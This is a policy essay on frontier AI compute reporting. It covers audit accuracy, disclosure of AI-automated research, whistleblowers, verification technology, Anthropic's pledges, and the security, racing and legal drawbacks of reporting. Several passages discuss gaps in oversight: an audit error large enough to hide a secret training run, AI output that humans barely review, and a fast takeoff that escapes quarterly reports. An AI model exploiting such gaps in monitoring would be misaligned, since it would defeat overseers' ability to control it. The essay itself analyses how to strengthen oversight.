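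A company can free up compute for safety research by cutting either what it uses to serve customers or what it uses for capabilities research. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the main version of the model, taking compute from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they are a reason to report the compute used for capabilities research, safety research and serving customers separately, so that a government could use the figures whichever policy it preferred.

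### How accurate would an audit be?

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, but this figure is an estimate rather than a trial result.

If the error is six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 20% for capabilities work could be using 26%. An official could still easily tell that company from one using 66%.

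But 6% of a very large company's compute is enough for a large training run. On You's figure for Anthropic, it would be worth about $600 million a quarter. If all of that paid for H100s at $2 an hour, an assumed price, it would buy 300 million chip-hours. At 40% of rated speed, those chips could perform:

(3 × 10^8) × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is four times the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American laws. An audit with an error this large could confirm that a company had slowed its research overall, but not rule out a secret training run.

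### Is AI doing the research?

An allocation report shows how much compute goes to research but not how much of that research is done by AI. Two companies might both use 66% of their compute for capabilities work, even if people design the experiments at one and AI designs nearly all of them at the other.

The Institute for Progress lists measures that would distinguish the two. They include the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones, how often people review or correct AI work, and how the number of human researchers is changing. The Institute also wants to know how far a company's internal models are ahead of those it has released. It recommends that companies publish this information voluntarily.

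Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 2026). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) details how such a requirement could work. The requirement would cover developers that had trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

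These developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated AI research. ARI modelled this on the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. Developers would report the share of compute used for autonomous AI work in each category of research, and the share of AI output that a person had examined. ARI prefers figures that an auditor can check, and would accept a company's own estimates only as a supplement.

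The share of AI output that people review could be a better warning than any training-run figure. In the previous section's example, half of one site's chips could do the work of about 8.6 million researchers. If the company had 2,000 human researchers, each would have to review 4,300 researcher-days of output every day to check everything. The share they reviewed would fall close to zero, even if the company never trained a larger model.

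The four-day deadline might matter less than it appears to. If automation rose by one percentage point a week, a company might never consider any single change material. The next quarterly report would show the total change, but in a fast takeoff the report could already be badly out of date.

### What companies have offered so far

Two months before Lifland's proposal, Anthropic published figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. For the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

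Anthropic's 6% figure for safety is a share of research compute, so it is larger than it would be as a share of all compute. In Dean and Larsen's first hypothetical disclosure, research other than capabilities work takes 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research compute.

One week of data is weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic did the measuring itself. But it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor these measures. The evaluators could then verify the figures Anthropic reports voluntarily.

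As of early December 2026, no company appears to have replied publicly to Lifland's proposal or to Dean and Larsen's, both less than a month old. In August, Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the Institute for Progress's broader recommendations. In Import AI (2026), he compared them to adding pedals and sensors to a car, so that the industry could slow down or change course in a crisis.

### Employees and officials inside the company

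Employees can see things an auditor may miss. The Institute for Progress notes that California's SB 53 protects workers who reasonably believe their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. A federal bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen protection for people who report security flaws, legal violations or dangers to the public. ARI also wants legal protection for whistleblowers, and would let their reports trigger a government examination.

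Allocation disclosures would give employees specific claims to check. An engineer who knew that a project listed as safety research was improving the next model could report a false statement. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks SB 53 requires, and later move them to a channel with stronger liability, such as financial reports. Anthropic may soon have such a channel, since it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to register shares for public sale.

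Whistleblowing works less well as AI does more of the research, because fewer people know what each project is for. This is one argument for putting officials inside companies. The Institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to place staff there, and recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year. ARI would create a permanent team like the one the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks.

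The officials would have to be independent for people to believe them. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the centre, since renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That raised concerns about the centre's independence. Companies might share less if they thought their information would go to political staff.

### What verification technology exists?

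The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that outsiders can verify, or soon will be able to, how much compute a company has and how it divides it between training and inference. For now, this mostly relies on human auditors, who need access and some trust. Some recent chips also offer confidential computing, which lets a company and an evaluator run agreed code on private data and see only the result. The Board warns that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every attack by a government.

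Other methods would require less trust, but they are immature and further from use. Meters attached to existing hardware can record power use and network traffic, which give clues about the type of work but can't show what the chips are computing. The Institute for Progress describes spot checks that would rerun a small sample of jobs to see whether the results match. It also suggests AI inspectors that would read a company's secrets, answer a narrow question such as whether it broke an agreement, and then have their memory wiped.

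*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes combining physical monitoring, repeated calculations on separate machines, and devices that copy network traffic. The system is only a design, so a regulator could not buy it.

New chips could provide stronger evidence. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* estimates that changing a chip would take more than two years, compared with perhaps a few months to add a small controller to a circuit board. The first suitable Nvidia chips would arrive in 2028 even if engineers already knew how to make the change. So for about the next two years, allocation reports will depend mainly on logs, bills and people.

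This may be enough within one country, where courts can punish false reports, but it is less likely to satisfy the United States and China. The AI 2040 plan sets out what the two countries might need in an arrangement called Plan A, one of the more durable policies that Larsen and Dean have in mind. It considers three levels of openness:

- **Total research transparency:** nearly all code, methods and experiments become public at once, while model parameters and some data stay secret.
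- **Filtered transparency:** research takes place inside a secure site, where auditors from both countries can check it. Researchers can come and go, and model parameters can be sent to the data centres that serve customers, but reports need both sides' approval before they leave.
- **Algorithmic security:** model parameters can still go to the data centres that serve customers, but researchers and auditors have to stay at the site and can't send information out.

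A separate arrangement, Plan S, would ban AI research that needs a lot of compute. Governments could then rely on compute declarations and physical inspections without looking at anyone's methods.

The plan favours total transparency because it would let independent experts check safety claims and help expose cheating, though research methods would leak. The plan would also separate the data centres used for research from those that serve customers. At sites that only serve customers, auditors would check that the chips ran approved models, so they would have far fewer jobs to classify than under Dean and Larsen's method.

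### Could anyone check Anthropic's pledges?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, but the pledges are still a useful test of what outsiders can verify.

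Anyone can check the pause on releases, because a general release is public. Judging whether the filters had really improved would require testing them.

No one can check the 14-day wait from outside the company. Dean and Larsen's logs would help a lot, because they would show which model handled each internal job, when it ran and which research jobs it started. An auditor could search the first two weeks for any use of the new model in capabilities research. Anthropic would have to say exactly when the two weeks began and whether a slightly different version counted as a new model. The auditor would also need to judge whether work described as safety research really was safety research. Outside evaluators working at Anthropic could do this audit if they had access to the logs.

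An auditor could check the pretraining delay more easily, because a frontier training run would probably be among the largest jobs in the logs. A published allocation report might not reveal the delay, since the company could move the chips to smaller experiments without changing its total for capabilities research. AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a model, but it fits the argument about software overhang.

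Even complete logs could show only that the run had not started by January. To confirm that Anthropic had delayed it by six weeks, an outsider would also need evidence of the original start date. The quarterly reports in BIS's draft rule, which covered plans for the next six months, could have supplied that date.

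## What could be regretted about compute reporting?

The six-month plans that could have confirmed Anthropic's delay are also what a rival or a foreign spy would most want to see. Reporting takes staff time too, and the reports can mislead officials or give them power that they misuse. The staff time is the easiest of these drawbacks to estimate.

### Paperwork and the law behind it

The dropped Commerce rule would have required more than the occasional email that Winter and Bullock describe. According to the Federal Register, a company would also have had to answer BIS's follow-up questions, fix an incomplete answer within 14 days, and clarify an unclear one within seven.

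BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to about 333 hours each for 15 companies. CCIA, a trade group for computer and internet companies, wrote in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) that this figure "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, listed the people who would have to contribute, including those who run the clusters, test the models, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. It wanted companies to report once a year. Neither group gave its own estimate of the hours.

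Suppose BIS was wrong by a factor of ten. At an assumed $200 an hour, each company would pay:

3,330 × $200 ≈ $670,000 a year

That is less than 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI development. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* also called the compliance costs minimal compared with the cost of large models and clusters.

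The burden of reporting would matter more in a slow takeoff, because smaller companies would have time to reach a fixed threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips at 40% of their rated speed, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the same run costs $35 million about four years later. The paperwork would then add about 2% to the cost of a start-up's only large run, which is noticeable but affordable.

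The legal objection was more serious. The affected AI companies accepted the basic idea of reporting, but others did not. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) describes technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attacking the use of emergency powers to demand the information.

Mehra (2025) sets out their legal case in *Executive Orders on AI*. Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act to obtain physical goods, such as military supplies in the Korean War and ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mehra argues that AI is not in short supply and that Biden's order collected facts mainly to prepare for future regulation, a purpose the Act does not cover.

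BIS justified the reporting duty by arguing that makers of military equipment increasingly rely on AI, so the government needs to know who is building the models and whether the models are reliable. That argument is reasonable, since the Act expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence. But a duty with a disputed legal basis could fail in court just when officials needed it. It would also depend on Congress renewing the Act. Mehra notes that Congress let the Act lapse in 1990, so it was not in force during the Gulf War. A six-month takeoff could fall within a similar gap. A law written for AI would avoid both problems without changing what companies report.

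### A file worth stealing

MIRI's *Response to BIS reporting requirements* (2024) supported the rule but warned that a leak of BIS's records would be a large security liability for data centres. MIRI also wanted BIS to collect much more information, including details of chip inventories, power contracts, access controls and staff vetting. This information would help officials, but it would also make the records more useful to anyone who stole them.

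*Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024), from the software trade group SIIA, objected to sending the notices by email and cited recent breaches of government-held information. Encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does not help if an attacker can read the inbox. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), which supported the rule as limited in scope, recommended end-to-end encryption, strict access controls and automated defences against phishing. These precautions are a small burden compared with the harm they could prevent.

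A thief would learn little from a list of large data centres, because anyone can find most of them in satellite pictures. Plans for future training runs would be more valuable, as would the location of a model's parameters and details of how well the company protects them. MIRI would put the location and the security measures in the highest of three tiers of secrecy. An agency could reduce the risk further by reading a company's security plans on site and keeping no copy.

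The danger depends on how long the file exists and what it leads to. If the chance of a serious breach is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in a ten-year takeoff is:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

The chance of a breach in a six-month takeoff is only about 1%. But that breach could lead a thief to a model able to do most AI research, while a breach early in a slow takeoff might reveal little that rivals could not guess.

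### Could reports give away methods?

AI 2040 gives rough guesses of how much of the progress in AI algorithms would leak under its three regimes: 67% with total research transparency, 47% with filtered transparency and 14% with algorithmic security. It says its writers are not security experts and would welcome better estimates.

Suppose a leading company's secret methods reduce the compute it needs tenfold. If these guessed percentages apply on a logarithmic scale, a rival that obtained the leaked share would need less compute by a factor of 4.7, 3 or 1.4.

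Those estimates are for regimes in which auditors or the public see the research itself. A compute report shows how much computing a company did, so it should reveal much less about the company's methods. But if a company declares 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases a model as good as those that took 10^26, its rivals learn that they could match those models with about a third of the compute, and may start looking for a way to do it.

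The leak would be worse if officials also asked about methods. MIRI wanted BIS to ask about new training techniques and recent breakthroughs in efficiency. The answers would help an agency see that its threshold had become too high, but they would also be very useful to a secret project abroad. Encryption would not fully solve this, because people can remember what they read. AI 2040 expects researchers entering and leaving the secure site to be the main source of leaks in the filtered regime. The risk from leaks is greatest in a fast takeoff with a foreign rival close behind.

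### Racing and seizure

If a company reads on a government website that a competitor is planning a training run ten times larger than any before, it might shorten its own safety tests to keep up.

AI 2040 makes the opposite argument about openness. If all companies could see and copy one another's methods, none would gain a lasting lead from a dangerous shortcut, so they would have less reason to look for one. For example, a company might stop working on models that reason in a form people can't read, because its competitors could copy any advance at once. But a compute report shows rivals that they are behind without giving them any methods to copy, so AI 2040's argument does little to address the concern about compute reporting.

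Confidential reports would keep the figures from competitors, but the figures could still lead officials to race. BIS's draft said the information would help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of powerful models. An official who saw American training runs getting smaller might therefore respond with subsidies, even though the same trend would relieve someone worried about takeoff. Reports could also calm a race if officials had been overestimating the other side, but this requires figures from both sides.

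A government might also try to take control of the leading project. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms, after the company refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Biden's reporting duty relied on the Act's power to gather information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use its much stronger power to compel companies to accept government orders.

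Rozenshtein thinks Biden's precedent makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all, although it does not make every demand lawful. So the reporting duty may have slightly strengthened a later government's legal position, even though the duty had ended a year earlier. A separate reporting law would not have set this precedent. Hegseth also did not need a compute report to identify Anthropic.

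Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their recommendations because they are concerned about government abuse. Their claim that reports give officials little to abuse is less convincing when the reports describe how to take over or shut down a site.

MIRI wanted operators to report where someone could switch off a cluster and who could order the shutdown. It cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours. This information could be vital in an emergency during a one-company takeoff, but it would also help a government that wanted to seize the company's computers. A law could reduce that danger by letting officials use the information only in emergencies and requiring them to tell the legislature promptly when they do.

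### Influence for the largest companies

Large companies could also use a reporting system to protect their position. Mehra warns that agencies with little expertise depend on industry for advice, which lets dominant AI firms push for rules that start-ups cannot afford. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) asked BIS to adjust the reporting rules so that they would not put open-source models at a disadvantage.

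The comments on the BIS rule contain a small example of this influence. CCIA and SIIA both urged BIS to follow the Frontier Model Forum's principles for counting compute, which Casper and colleagues criticise for leaving out discarded branches of training. SIIA was right that BIS needed a consistent method. But if an agency adopts an industry body's method unchanged, the companies that file the reports have decided what to leave out.

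This would do the most harm in a slow takeoff, when new companies have time to challenge the leaders. In a takeoff lasting a few months, start-ups would have little chance of catching up under any reporting rule.

### When a quiet report misleads

An official may see no large new run in a company's report and conclude that little is happening. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that the company has begun a takeoff on its existing chips. A company in that position would declare no larger run in 80% of quarters, because it no longer needs one. An ordinary company would declare none in 50% of quarters. After a quiet quarter, the chance of a takeoff is:

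(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 15%

The quiet report should therefore make the official slightly more worried. With different numbers it could be mildly reassuring, but either way it would not show that the company was safe.

MIRI considers pretraining compute an imperfect guide to risk but the best measure available, at least as of 2024. It suggested that companies file reports each quarter and also report important changes to their plans promptly, for example within a business week. These prompt updates would make it harder to start a risky run just after a quarterly report, but a takeoff that needs no declared run would still go unreported.

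The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports so that they gave a more valid picture of test results and safety practices. SIIA worried that BIS would receive more information than it could use. Both concerns are reasonable, since a short report can omit a warning and officials can overlook one in a long report.

### What happened with cash reports

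The United States has long had a reporting duty triggered by a numerical threshold. Since 1972, banks and other financial institutions have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day to the Treasury, to help investigators find money laundering and other crimes.

Financial institutions filed about 167 million currency transaction reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. Law enforcement agencies looked at roughly 9 million of them, about 5.4%, through the Treasury's search portal. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. In 2023, agencies looked at less than 3% of the ten years' reports, counting both routes.

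The reports still have uses. In 66.8% of the tax-crime investigations that the IRS (2026) opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject appeared in a cash report. But that doesn't show how many of the cases depended on the reports. Only 11.7% of its investigations began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires both cash reports and reports of suspicious activity.

Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, thinks the system has failed. Institutions filed 28.7 million reports of all kinds in fiscal 2025, and Anthony estimates that these started only about 275 IRS investigations. He also cites an estimate that complying with the Act costs $59 billion a year. The comparison is too harsh, because it counts new cases at only one agency and the $59 billion covers more than filing reports. But Anthony makes a good point that if most reports help only after investigators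 already suspect someone, investigators could get a warrant and ask the bank for the records then.

A law could instead require companies to keep records of their training runs and hand them over when officials had a reason to ask. This would cost less than regular reporting and would not create a central file that could be stolen. It could work well in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one officials might not know whom to ask until it was too late.

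A compute agency is unlikely to receive more reports than it can read. Fifteen companies reporting every quarter would file 600 reports in ten years, few enough for one official to read them all. An outdated threshold is the greater concern, judging by the history of cash reports. The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

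Winter and Bullock prefer a threshold set by an agency to one fixed in a statute. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, so within months it would have missed DeepSeek's V3, and changing the figure would have required another bill. But the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold by regulation, and it has stayed the same for half a century.

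Compute reporting may be regretted if people come to rely on an old threshold. The IRS defends its current threshold for cash reports by noting that nearly half of its new investigations had a main subject with a cash report below $20,000. Officials who use compute reports could become just as attached to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP after it stops being useful. A law could prevent this by making the threshold expire every two years unless the agency publishes reasons for keeping it.

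Governments can still abandon a reporting duty quickly. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted about 99% of the entities that had been required to report their owners, according to GAO. Compute reporting could disappear the same way, as the BIS rule did. If takeoff is slow and the threshold is fixed, governments neglecting the rule may be a bigger danger than the rule becoming permanent.

### Does reporting take the place of limits?

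Someone who wants binding limits on AI could object that reporting takes political effort away from them. Winter and Bullock note that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. Lawmakers who had just passed a reporting law might see no need to return to AI for several years, and in a fast takeoff that might be too late to pass binding limits.

Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that supporters of a ban should back reporting anyway, because a treaty against frontier AI development had no realistic chance in the near future. By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders had called for common limits and Anthropic had delayed a training run. A treaty may still be unlikely, but binding limits of some kind look more likely than they did in April, which makes the objection stronger.

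The main reply is that officials can't enforce a limit on training without knowing who has the computers to break it. MIRI supported the BIS rule partly because the reported information could help prevent or halt dangerous AI development. This is a good argument for including reporting in any law that limits training, but it doesn't show that reporting should come first, or that a government with one chance to legislate should settle for reporting alone.

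### Public or confidential?

Any reporting duty takes staff time and legislative effort, and officials can misread any report. The other drawbacks depend more on what companies must report and who sees it.

| Cost | Confidential reports | Public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between companies | Rivals learn little unless the file leaks | Rivals see one another's figures and plans |
| Theft | The agency has to protect the file | Foreign rivals can read it without stealing it |
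| False reassurance | Outsiders can't correct the agency's mistakes | Outside experts can point out mistakes |
| Government abuse | Harder for the public to notice | Easier to notice, but site details are open to everyone |
| Influence of large companies | They can negotiate the counting rules in private | Smaller rivals can see and challenge the counts |

Publication can also distort companies' choice of research. AI 2040 warns that total openness could discourage safety research whose results would make a company look bad. Publishing how much compute goes to safety research could have a similar effect, because a company might favor projects that raise the figure over projects that uncover problems.

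A government could keep plans and site details confidential and publish each company's total compute a year later. In a slow takeoff, this would let outsiders check the agency's work without telling rivals much about current plans. If progress were ten times as fast, a year's delay would cover as much progress as used to take ten years, and the public would have to rely on the agency's judgement.
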